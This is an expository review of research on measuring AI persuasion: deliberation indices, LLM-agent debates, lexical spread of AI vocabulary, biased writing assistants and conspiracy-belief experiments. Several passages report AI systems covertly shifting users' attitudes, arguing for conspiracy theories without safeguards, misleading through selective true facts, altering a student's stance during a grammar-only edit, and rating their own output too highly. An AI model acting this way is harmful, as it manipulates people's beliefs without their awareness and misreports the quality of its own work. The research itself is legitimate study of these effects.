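In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues applied the index to 19 citizen deliberation forums, and it rose in the vast majority of them. Some of the rise may come from just answering the questionnaire, as it did among McGuire's students.

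Researchers could calculate the DRI for people who had each talked to an AI alone, since the formula uses only their answers. The result would need careful interpretation, because *Deliberative reason index*, a chapter on the method, treats reasoning as something a group does together. Suppose a chatbot gave a thousand people the same three reasons for a basic income, and they all accepted both the reasons and the policy on its authority. Every pair of people would then match on both, and the group would score 1. Adding a control group wouldn't solve this problem, because the conversations would have caused the rise in the score.

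### When models deliberate with one another

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), a review of AI-assisted deliberation, lists both the DQI and the DRI among the measures researchers use. But in much of the newest work with these measures, researchers have language models debate one another and include no human conversation.

Flechtner reports 1,980 runs, each with five AI agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The agents answered the survey twice in every run, and in two thirds of the runs they also discussed the topic for two rounds. When their instructions spelled out what good deliberation requires, the agents' DRI rose by about 0.029, compared with about 0.099 in the human assemblies.

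The two gains can be compared only roughly. The models' gain over answering the survey twice plausibly lies between −0.004 and 0.076, and the human gain between 0.026 and 0.196. The human gain is also a simple before-and-after difference, so it may include some of the effect of answering twice. The models did best on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle, where the gain was about 0.24. Their scores fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala.

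These findings show that the two kinds of measure can give different results, though they aren't evidence about people who have talked to an AI. On an automated score related to the DQI, the models' discussions averaged 2.94 out of 4 and those in a human deliberative poll averaged 2.98. The models' discussions were polite and well justified, but the agents started with only about a third of the human diversity of views and rarely defended positions that were really incompatible.

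In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had six agents with the profiles of Korean citizens debate a policy for three rounds. In another condition, each agent spoke just as often but never saw what the others had said. These monologues scored at least as high on justification as the real debates (2.15 against 1.95 out of 3). The researchers also compared debates in which 47 per cent of agents changed sides with debates in which none did. Agents in the two groups gave about the same number of distinct reasons (about four each), but more of the agents in the debates where no one changed sides gave reasons for both sides.

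Models can produce reasons for any position on request, which may set them apart from most people, though practised debaters can do it too. Someone who gives a long, balanced list of reasons may have reconsidered their position, or may not have listened at all.

### Does the change spread to connected beliefs?

Another way to find out whether someone has taken in an argument is to look at their related beliefs. If Ruth now thinks that people keep working when the state pays them unconditionally, she should also be less convinced that benefits need strict conditions to keep people in work. Political scientists call it "dynamic constraint" when a change in one attitude comes with changes in related ones.

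People show much less dynamic constraint than one might expect, meaning that changing one attitude need not change related ones. Coppock and Green (2022) found this in experiments with members of the public and political elites, even among people whose attitudes fitted together closely. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022), The Journal of Politics 84(2)* corrects nine misstatements but leaves the conclusion in place. On average, the effect on attitudes the researchers hadn't targeted was small and indistinguishable from zero.

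If elites don't work out the consequences of a new opinion, it is puzzling that their opinions are so consistent. Coppock and Green suggest that others may be more likely to rebuke elites for inconsistent positions. People could then learn which opinions belong together without knowing why, a distinction Converse drew. This is also a reason to be cautious about the DRI, because a group could score well by having learned the usual package of reasons and policies.

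Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt, in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, tried to be more precise about where a change should spread. They mapped how people's attitudes were connected and used the map to predict which ones should change and by how much. They tested these predictions in two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, a researcher's 2025 blog post, cites both this study and Coppock and Green's as evidence that the spread is weak. One explanation it discusses is "cognitive intractability", which roughly means that people can revise one belief but can't work through everything connected to it.

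A weak spread is also hard to detect. Suppose a conversation lowers the belief that people would stop working by 20 points, and this lowers support for strict benefit conditions by 6 points. If the standard deviation is 30 points for both, researchers would need about 36 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the direct change, and about 400 per group for the same chance of detecting the indirect one. An experiment with only enough people to detect the direct change can easily miss the spread.

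Little of this work involves conversations with AI. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, listed the effect on related beliefs as a question for future research. But Costello and colleagues found that people who came to doubt one conspiracy theory believed others slightly less. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), another review, describes an experiment by Karakaş and Jaeger which suggests that such effects have limits. A conversation with an AI weakened people's beliefs that eating meat is necessary and that it is natural, but left another belief about meat unchanged.

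Testing whether a change in belief also changes the attitude that rests on it seems more promising. In the experiments in *When Information Affects Attitudes*, a language model first asked people about a deeply held attitude and the belief they considered central to it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to read an AI-written factual argument against that belief, one against another relevant belief they hadn't mentioned, or an unrelated text. Both arguments weakened the beliefs they targeted, and the effects lasted at least a week. But the argument against the central belief changed the attitude more, and for longer.

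So the reasons people give are at least part of why they hold a view. Otherwise, it shouldn't matter whether an argument targeted a reason they had named or one they hadn't. The design would work equally well with reasons collected after a persuasive conversation. Researchers could argue against one of Omar's new reasons, such as the help for carers, and see whether his rating falls. If it stays at 55, he probably holds the view for some other reason.

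Someone who changes one belief but not others may still be reasoning well. Ruth could support a basic income because it would help carers and still want strict conditions on unemployment benefit, since the two have little to do with each other. If all her opinions shifted towards the AI's, including unrelated ones, she might just have come to favour the AI's side. Researchers should therefore name in advance some beliefs that ought to change and some that ought not to.

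### Letting a model count the reasons

Reading thousands of open answers is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. To measure argument repertoire, Jang and colleagues told a model to list each speaker's distinct reasons for either position, count repeated reasons only once and not invent any. Given the same instructions and debates, Claude Opus 5.5 counted 4.8 reasons per speaker by the end, while Gemini 3.1 Pro counted 3.4. A difference of that size between judges could easily exceed the effect of a ten-minute conversation, so researchers must use the same judge for every answer.

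Models may also rate their own work too highly. The main debates in that study were between agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. When the same model rated the agents' justification, its scores averaged 2.75 out of 3, while the other two judges' scores averaged 1.95.

Those two did not agree with each other very well either. Researchers usually express such agreement as kappa, which removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

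kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two coders agree on 70 per cent of messages and would agree on 60 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. Jang and colleagues used a version that gives partial credit for near misses. The kappa between Claude and Gemini was 0.27 for justification, compared with 0.66 for respect and 0.71 for whether a speaker had responded to someone else.

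Human coders did no better when two of the researchers scored 105 of the messages by hand. Their kappa for justification was 0.19, and their average scores were 1.36 and 2.39. That gap is wider than the one between GPT-6-sol and the other models, so the scale itself is part of the problem. Whether a reason is "complete" is subjective, especially in messages of two or three sentences.

Choosing the better of two arguments may be easier than scoring each one. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open models on pairs of arguments that human raters had already compared. The best model's agreement with the human choices was a kappa of 0.49. The models were small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026. Only one person had judged each pair, so some of the disagreement must come from the human judgments.

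Random scoring errors make a real effect harder to see, but a judge that prefers the style of AI-written prose can create a false one. People who have just talked to an AI may write a little more like it, so their reasons would seem to have improved when only their phrasing had. Hiding from the judge which answers came after the conversation doesn't help if the style reveals them. A researcher could have a model reduce every answer to a list of claims in standard wording, and have people check a sample of the lists against the originals before anyone scores them.

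## Do wording and belief move together?

People can pick up an AI's wording without changing their view, as Greta did with "cautious support", or change their view and still post much the same things as before. Sometimes what people write also seems to change what they think.

### Words that spread through speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words far more often than people did. When GPT-3.5 revised scientific abstracts, the odds of finding "delve" in them rose about 380-fold. Such words soon became more common in published text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, cites an estimate based on this vocabulary that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research.

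The pattern also appears outside science and in languages other than English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave a GPT-4.1 model the first halves of sentences from news stories published before ChatGPT, had it finish them, and listed the words it used much more often than the journalists had. In news from 2023 and 2024, the top 20 words on each language's list were on average 15.1 per cent more common than in 2020 and 2021. Words that the model and the journalists had used equally often became 4.5 per cent less common, so news writing had not simply become wordier.

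But an AI may have written some of those sentences, so the journalists' own vocabulary may not have changed. To find out which words people choose for themselves, researchers have therefore turned to unscripted speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues published the best-known study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, in 2024 and have since expanded it to 824,634 podcast episodes. They trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech from the audio and dropped episodes in which people seemed to be reading from a script.

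Words also become more or less common for reasons unrelated to AI, as "pandemic" did. To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, Yakura and colleagues built a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words whose use had followed the same path as "delve" during the six years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They chose words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do and left out close synonyms, because someone who starts saying "delve" may say "explore" less.

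Suppose that before the release "delve" appears in 1.4 per cent of episodes, and two other words appear in 1 and 2 per cent. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the two words reproduce the figure for "delve":

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

After the release, the two words rise to 1.1 and 2.1 per cent of episodes, so the prediction for "delve" is 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 2.1 = 1.5 per cent. If "delve" appears in 2.16 per cent, it is 44 per cent more common than predicted.

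Yakura and colleagues found an excess of 44 per cent over the prediction in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a plausible range of 22 to 63 per cent. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the calculation for 100 comparison words. None strayed as far from its prediction after the release, relative to how well the prediction had fitted before. They also tested 28 earlier dates as false release dates. Use of the words ChatGPT favours most did not accelerate after the false dates, but use of 28 of the top 36 accelerated after the real one.

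In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) made a simpler comparison, between 20 words associated with AI and their synonyms, using 22 million words from 17 podcasts. If the hosts had simply begun to talk more about investigating things, "explore" and "examine" should have become more common along with "delve". After 2022, use of the AI-associated words rose by a weighted average of about 23 per cent, while use of the synonyms rose by only about 3 per cent, which could be chance. The changes varied among the 20 words, with "surpass" more than doubling and "crucial" falling by a quarter.

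By early 2026, people on podcasts were saying "delve" less than they would have without ChatGPT, by 15 per cent in science and technology and 35 per cent in a general sample. The decline began around the time the public learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI and OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with a model that used it less. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) describes this as a "boom and bust", in which people drop a word once it makes them sound like a machine. Anyone counting only "delve" would now conclude that AI's influence had disappeared, although "boast" and "meticulous" have stayed more common.

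### Copying a word without a belief

Podcast transcripts don't show what the speakers believe, or whether a host got a word from ChatGPT or from a colleague. Yakura and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of nine things in the pictures, the researchers randomly chose one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", for the chatbot to use consistently. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice.

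This is a very clear case of wording changing without belief, since calling something a mug instead of a cup doesn't commit anyone to a different belief. It also doesn't seem to be limited to conversations with machines. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that people adapted their style to the model about as much as they do to another person.

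Political words are harder to interpret. A man who used to call a basic income "a handout" and now calls it "a floor" may have copied the AI's word, as Greta did, or he may have come to see the policy differently. His choice of word is weak evidence either way, and a researcher would learn more from his answer to the question about a monthly sum.

### When the text takes another position

AI can change the position a text takes as well as its vocabulary. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an AI. About half of the 55 had it generate much of the text. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote without AI.

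The heavy users chose to rely on the AI, so some of them may have had little to say about money to begin with. They also felt their essays were less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as everyone else was. Others may therefore have had a firm opinion and handed in a neutral essay because it was good enough.

A second test avoids the problem that people choose whether to use AI. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models edit 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for such cars, because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. When the researchers asked a Claude model to correct only the grammar, it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. The student had no part in the edit, so their opinion can't have changed.

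### Opinions that follow the writing

In these cases people's wording changed but, as far as anyone knows, their beliefs did not. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked whether changing people's wording can also change their beliefs. They had 1,506 Americans write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3 and set by the researchers to favour one side, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused.

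Participants whose assistant praised social media were twice as likely as the control group to argue, in a given sentence of their posts, that social media is good for society. Some of this was due to convenience, since the people who finished fastest were the most affected. But the assistant also seemed to influence their answers to a later survey, which they completed without its help. In that survey, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The posts shifted by about 0.5 SD and the survey answers by about 0.2 SD, so someone who had read only the posts would have overestimated the change of opinion by a factor of more than two.

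Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) gives details of both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, participants wrote about standardised tests in education while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of the tests. On a five-point scale, their attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who had written alone.

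In the second experiment, participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so few would have remembered their first answer well enough to repeat it. As in the first experiment, the attitudes of people who saw biased suggestions moved toward the AI's position, while the control group's did not.

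Most participants didn't notice. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The 2023 experiment may help explain why. At the end, Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they had thought of social media before writing the post, and even these recollections leaned toward the assistant's side by 0.14 SD. People who misremember their old view as close to their new one have no reason to suspect that anything influenced them.

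Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias in AI autocomplete suggestions before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people a chatbot's instructions halved its effect, but those instructions named the position it would argue for. A general warning leaves writers to spot the bias themselves as the AI completes their sentences.

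The failed warnings make politeness a less likely explanation, since a warning should have encouraged someone like Tom to keep his answer the same. The survey also mixed the question about the essay topic with unrelated ones, which made it harder to guess what the researchers were looking for.

### Persuading oneself by writing

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether the AI's suggestions worked only because people found the arguments in them convincing. In the first experiment, a third group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list and then wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so the researchers conclude that part of the influence comes from people putting the AI's views into their own writing.

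Psychologists have several theories of how writing something could persuade the writer, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to choose between them. In cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable after writing something they don't believe, so they adjust their attitude to match. In self-perception theory, people who aren't sure what they think infer it from what they have written, much as a stranger would. A third possibility, "biased scanning", is that writing about one side brings the reasons for that side to mind.

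Under the third theory, the writer is in the same position as Omar, so listing the opposing case before the survey should undo much of the shift. Under the first two, the shift would depend more on whether people feel that the words are their own. Kelman's seventh-grade pupils fit that idea, because those whose attitudes changed less could attribute their essays to the promised reward. Someone who accepts an autocomplete suggestion can't explain it that way, because they could have ignored it without losing anything.

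About 30 per cent of participants accepted none of the suggested words, yet their attitudes also shifted. They may have absorbed the suggestions by reading them, or borrowed the ideas and put them in their own words. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so this group probably included many opponents of the AI's position, which makes their shift more surprising.

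The list also differed from the suggestions in ways that have nothing to do with writing. People read the list before they started, whereas the suggestions appeared one at a time and fitted the sentence they were writing. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same suggestions as they typed and let only a random half insert them. It would also need a follow-up survey weeks later, since nobody has yet tested whether the shift lasts that long.

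### Beliefs that people do not post

In the 2026 experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, changes in people's beliefs often didn't show up in their writing. The researchers recruited 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI argue for or against it.

In the first of four experiments, the AI was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Average belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Although these averages are similar, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it.

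Costello and colleagues also found ways to limit the harm. When they told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its case for a theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its case against one worked about as well as before. Even that increase is a little disturbing, because it suggests that a model can mislead people by presenting true facts selectively. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

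The fourth experiment compared belief with expression. Its 1,272 participants each talked to one of four AI models. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. Five language models then scored each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). The table leaves out GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to argue for the theories or argued against them.

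| Model | Belief after arguments for the theory (points) | Belief after arguments against it (points) | Share who would post in favour, after arguments for it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | +4.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | +8.5 |

On average, these models moved belief by about 20 points in either direction. Their effect on what people were willing to post was far less symmetrical. Arguments for a theory only slightly raised the share of people who would post in favour of it, and each of the three increases could be due to chance. Across all four models, arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.

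These figures come from Costello and colleagues' main measure, which multiplies how far a post leans from neutral by the writer's stated chance of sharing it. Suppose a woman writes a post that scores 80, which is 30 points above neutral, and gives a 40 per cent chance of sharing it. Her result is 30 × 0.4 = 12. After the conversation she writes a firmer post that scores 90 but gives only a 30 per cent chance of sharing it. Her result is 40 × 0.3 = 12, so the measure shows no change, although her wording has followed her belief. The finding is therefore about what people would say in public, and they may well have written more favourable posts that they would not have shared.

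Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing things that may be false, because doing so can damage their reputation. Someone may rate their belief that the moon landings were faked at 75 in a private survey and still not want to share the claim with friends. Caution works against the effect of stronger belief on sharing after the AI has argued for a theory, and adds to the effect of weaker belief after it has argued against one. The asymmetry was just as large among people whose belief had not moved toward the AI's position, so some of them must have changed what they would post without changing their minds.

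The researchers also argue that participants' wish to please them can't explain the gap, because it should have affected the ratings and the posts equally. That isn't certain, because Tom might raise a rating to be helpful but refuse to say he would spread a rumour, and a group of people like him would produce this pattern.

### With only the text, or only the ratings

A researcher who has only people's texts can therefore overestimate or underestimate a change in belief. The posts in the 2023 experiment exaggerated the change of opinion, while a researcher relying on the mock posts about conspiracy theories would have missed most of a 20-point rise in belief. Changes in an individual's beliefs are even harder to judge. Changes in belief and in the posting measure had a correlation of 0.41 among people who heard arguments for a theory and 0.34 among those who heard arguments against one.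 Squaring these correlations shows that changes in one measure accounted for only about 17 and 12 per cent of the variation in the other.

Text was an imperfect guide to opinion before AI had any part in it. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, compared tweets by 1,129 Americans with the same people's survey answers about Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and vaccines. The researchers who read the tweets almost never recognised the people who had given neutral answers. Leaving those people aside, about 30 per cent of the users whose tweets seemed to favour masks or vaccines had opposed them in the survey. (The sample deliberately included many opponents, so the error would probably be smaller among ordinary users.)

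Some of these people had changed their minds between the survey and the tweet. But a person's answers to two surveys equally far apart matched more often than a survey answer and a tweet did, so changes of mind can't explain all of the mismatches. Joseph and colleagues suspect that people tend to tweet once they have made up their minds. That would be a serious problem for a study of AI persuasion, where a typical change is from 40 to 55. Ruth, for example, might not have posted about a basic income at either point.

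Researchers who have to rely on text can reduce these errors. They can use speech, or block pasting as Costello and colleagues did, so that the words at least come from the person. They can compare the texts with those of a control group to identify words that are spreading anyway. They can also show a sample of the writers their own texts and ask whether these reflect what they think. Some of the heavy AI users in Abdulhai and colleagues' study might have said no.

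A researcher who has only ratings will confuse Greta with Ruth, and will also miss the effect on other people, who see users' posts but not their survey answers. If an assistant slants what its users write more than what they believe, as in the 2023 experiment, their readers will see a more one-sided debate than the writers' own opinions would have produced. If people keep a new belief in a conspiracy theory to themselves, it won't spread through their posts, even if their ratings have changed a lot.

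Researchers who collect both writing and ratings must decide which to ask for first. People who write first may persuade themselves, especially if autocomplete is finishing their sentences. People who rate first may then mainly mention reasons that fit their rating, as Zaller and Feldman's respondents seem to have done. Researchers can measure both problems by randomizing the order.

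## How can reasoning be told from repetition?

People can rate a policy and write about it sincerely while only repeating what an AI told them. Suppose an AI tells Ruth that unemployment benefit can discourage people from working because they lose it when they take a job, whereas everyone keeps a basic income whatever they earn. The next day, a researcher asks Ruth why she favours a basic income. "It doesn't punish you for working," she says. "On benefits you lose the money when you find a job, but you'd keep this."

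Ruth's answer is accurate, fluent and in her own words. The researcher then changes one premise. Suppose the state pays every adult $1,000 a month, but takes back a dollar for each dollar they earn until the payment is gone. Would people still have as much reason to work? "Yes," she says, "because a basic income doesn't punish you for working."

Someone who takes a job at $800 a month ends up with $1,800 under the original scheme but $1,000 under the new one, the same as if they had not taken the job. Ruth has kept the conclusion although the reason for it no longer applies. Omar, who heard the same argument, says at once that the new scheme is as bad as the old benefits. His rating may still go back to 40 next week, since people can follow an argument without giving it much weight.

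### Why similar wording settles little

Ruth's first answer paraphrased the argument well. If a researcher had only that answer, comparing its wording with the AI's messages would not show whether she understood the argument, because people can reword an argument without understanding it, and people who understand it may still keep the original wording.

Suppose the AI writes, "People keep the payment when they take a job, so work always leaves them better off." One participant later writes, "People lose the payment when they take a job, so work always leaves them better off." The two sentences contain 17 different words between them and share 15, or 88 per cent, but the participant's conclusion no longer follows from the premise. Another participant writes, "My cousin turned down shifts because each one cut her benefit." She shares no words with the AI, but she gives her own example, which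 fits the reasoning.

Software that compares meanings instead of words would probably detect the nonsense and recognise the cousin. It would also give Ruth's first answer a high score, because she said what the AI had said. Someone who understands an argument perfectly may also use the AI's exact words, as a good mathematician may state a theorem in the textbook's words.

A participant's final answer may also resemble the AI's messages because the AI repeated what the participant had said. Wardle and colleagues noticed that the chatbot in the conspiracy conversations from Costello and colleagues' experiment often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, although nobody had instructed it to. One of these techniques is to reflect people's own points back to them.

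Similarity between a person's argument and the AI's is better evidence of where the argument came from than of whether the person reasoned about it. If half of the AI group mentions losing benefits and hardly anyone in the control group does, the idea probably came from the conversation.

### Recall and explanation

The simplest further test is to ask for the argument again after a week or a month, without showing the conversation. This rules out copying from the screen and holding a sentence in mind for a few minutes. It doesn't rule out rote learning, since people can remember advertising jingles from childhood. Forgetting is also ambiguous, because Ruth could have understood the argument and been persuaded by it before forgetting it.

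Asking for an explanation is more demanding. In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand something. Li and colleagues cite this work and a 2013 study by Fernbach and colleagues, in which people who explained step by step how a policy would bring about its effects became humbler about their knowledge and less extreme in their views. Listing reasons for a position, as people do when researchers measure argument repertoire, doesn't have the same effect.

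To test Ruth, a researcher could ask what would happen to a particular carer in the first month of a basic income: how much money the carer would receive, which paid hours she might give up, and who would fund it. If Ruth has only the phrase "it would help carers", she will quickly run out of answers. But if an AI has already worked through these questions with her, she can recite those answers too.

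People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor substitute for their explanations. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who reflected in writing rated their understanding of the policy 0.20 SD lower than people who watched an unrelated video. People who talked to a chatbot that asked similar questions showed no such drop. They may have filled gaps in their thinking during the conversation, or a pleasant conversation may have kept them from noticing the gaps.

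The writers' positions also became slightly more extreme than the video group's, by 0.14 SD, the opposite of what Fernbach and colleagues found. This result could be due to chance, since it was one of many exploratory comparisons. It may also have occurred because Li and colleagues didn't ask people to trace how the policy would work.

### Objections and changed premises

Researchers can also raise an objection and see how people respond. Someone who has memorised one side of a case will struggle if the objection is new to them. New objections are hard to find because a persuasive AI makes dozens of claims in a conversation and often answers the usual objections before anyone raises them. Researchers therefore have to check each transcript to make sure the objection hasn't already come up.

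The question that caught Ruth out is a transfer test, which requires people to apply an argument to a case where they haven't seen it used. A single yes-or-no question is easy to get right by luck, so these questions work better in pairs. One question includes a change that breaks the argument, and the other includes a change that leaves it intact, such as paying the money weekly instead of monthly. Someone who gives the same answer to both will get one wrong, and someone who guesses will get both right only a quarter of the time.

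This test also needs a control group, because some people could answer correctly before they spoke to the AI. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in the control group can state the argument about keeping the payment, compared with 70 in the AI group. Suppose also that 15 in the control group and 25 in the AI group can state it and get both changes right. In that case, the conversation taught 50 people in every 100 to state the argument, but only 10 to use it.

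People who understand an argument can still fail a transfer test because they misread the new scheme or refuse to take an imaginary policy seriously. Before asking whether the argument still holds, the researcher can ask how much money someone with an $800 job would have under each scheme, and exclude the answers of people who get this wrong.

No two participants have the same conversation, so fixed transfer questions, like fixed knowledge tests, may not fit what each participant discussed. A language model could draft a pair of questions from each transcript, and people could check a sample to make sure the questions are equally hard.

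A planted error would test whether people evaluate arguments as they hear them. AI models produce bad arguments often enough for this to matter. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 Italians each talk to a model once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. A classifier found a logical fallacy in about one message in six, from people and models alike. The figure is rough, because the researchers had to translate the messages into English before classifying them. If an AI gave three sound arguments and one faulty one, and participants later repeated all four equally readily, they were probably not checking any of them. (The researchers would have to explain the error afterwards.)

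### An AI that corrects only the wording

Someone who writes with an AI's help may produce a better argument just because the AI improved the prose. To remove this effect, researchers can give the control group an AI that only corrects grammar. José Ramón Enríquez of Stanford University used this control in two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants in total, reported in *Beyond argumentation*.

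In the main condition, people had a "Socratic dialogue" in which the AI prompted them to put supporting arguments into words. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, the AI introduced no outside information, so participants had no new arguments from the AI to repeat.

The first experiment, on gun regulation based on mental health, compared Socratic dialogue to grammar correction, reflective writing and an AI that helped people regulate their emotions. People with extreme positions became more moderate after the Socratic dialogue than in the other conditions. The second experiment compared the dialogue to grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter ID requirements. People with extreme positions again became more moderate, and they also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

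Extreme ratings tend to drift back toward the average, but they should do so equally in both groups. Both groups used an AI, so its novelty can't explain the difference. Politeness is harder to rule out, because an AI that keeps asking for reasons gives people some idea that the researchers want them to reconsider, while an AI that fixes commas doesn't. The donations make this explanation less likely but don't eliminate it.

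Enríquez also analysed the transcripts to find out why people's views had become more moderate. People had paid more attention to other perspectives, but their arguments had not improved. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that deliberation works by exposing people to better arguments. It fits Zaller and Feldman's account, in which an answer changes when different considerations come to mind, as does the finding that the effects had partly faded a month later.

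The explanation is less certain than the effect because Enríquez didn't randomly assign anyone to consider other perspectives. People whose views were already softening may have become more willing to mention the other side. Small improvements in argument quality are also hard to detect, and Jang and colleagues' human coders disagreed with each other when they tried.

The moderation hardly spread to issues participants had not discussed, which suggests that they hadn't simply become more moderate in general. They could still have understood the arguments they heard, since a good point about abortion has no bearing on voter ID. The effects were concentrated among people who had been less sure of their views, were more easily swayed by political elites and had little contact with the other party. For some of them, the dialogue may have been the first time anyone had asked for their reasons.

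Li and colleagues' chatbot also only asked questions. Thirty per cent of the people who used it changed their rating of the policy during those seven minutes, compared with 23 per cent of those who wrote alone and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. The conversation therefore moved roughly 13 more people in every 100 than the video did, and the chatbot's arguments can't explain the difference unless it didn't follow its instructions. The others caught up during the group discussion that followed.

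### People argue back less with an AI

People seem less inclined to argue back when an AI argues for a position than when a person does. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI, and others thought they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote every reply and always argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more.

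In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less open to persuasion. Many said that it can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in trying to persuade an AI, so they become more open to its view instead of defending their own.

The researchers randomly assigned what people believed about their partner, but not how much people argued, and those who found the messages convincing would have had less reason to object. A direct test would require everyone to write one objection to every message. If Tomaino is right, whether people think their partner is an AI should then matter much less.

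Other results conflict. PsyPost reports on an experiment with debates on subjects such as a basic income, in which people who believed their opponent was an AI were more likely to shift their opinions. But participants were guessing what their opponent was, and people who guess "AI" may be easier to persuade. Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference in their experiment on conspiracy theories, and Ballot and colleagues found that people changed their opinions more when they thought their partner was human. People may care enough about a conspiracy theory to defend it against anyone, but be less inclined to argue with an AI about when to go jogging.

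If people do argue less with an AI, their silence is hard to interpret. A participant who lets ten claims pass may agree with them, may not have thought about them, or may disagree and see no use in saying so. They may also leave without trying out any objections. Carrillo and colleagues offered participants ready-made replies in the first three rounds, such as "What you wrote is incorrect because…", to encourage them to look for mistakes. Everyone received these prompts, so the study can't show whether they helped.

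### Supplying the other side or having people build it

A chatbot can present the opposing case itself or have the user construct it. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a study of 527 Americans. Some participants defended their own view of an issue such as postal voting while the AI supplied counterarguments. Others argued against their own view while the AI defended it. A small group of 58 wrote essays for or against their own view without an AI.

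People who defended their own view became less hostile to the other side and moved 0.20 SD further toward its position than the devil's advocates did. Zhu and colleagues had expected the devil's advocates to become less hostile, since psychologists have found that people persuade themselves more durably with arguments they generate. Hearing the AI's counterarguments moved people who defended their own view 0.43 SD further than writing an essay for their own side did. For the devil's advocates, talking to the AI had no detectable advantage over writing an essay.

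People therefore changed their opinions faster when they were given the counterarguments. They may have adopted the AI's points without much thought, but the AI may also have made a better case than they could have made themselves. Arguing against your own view is hard, and devil's advocates who talked to the AI felt 0.53 SD less able to see the other side than those who wrote essays. They did better when the AI discussed the issue in a friendly way than when it debated them.

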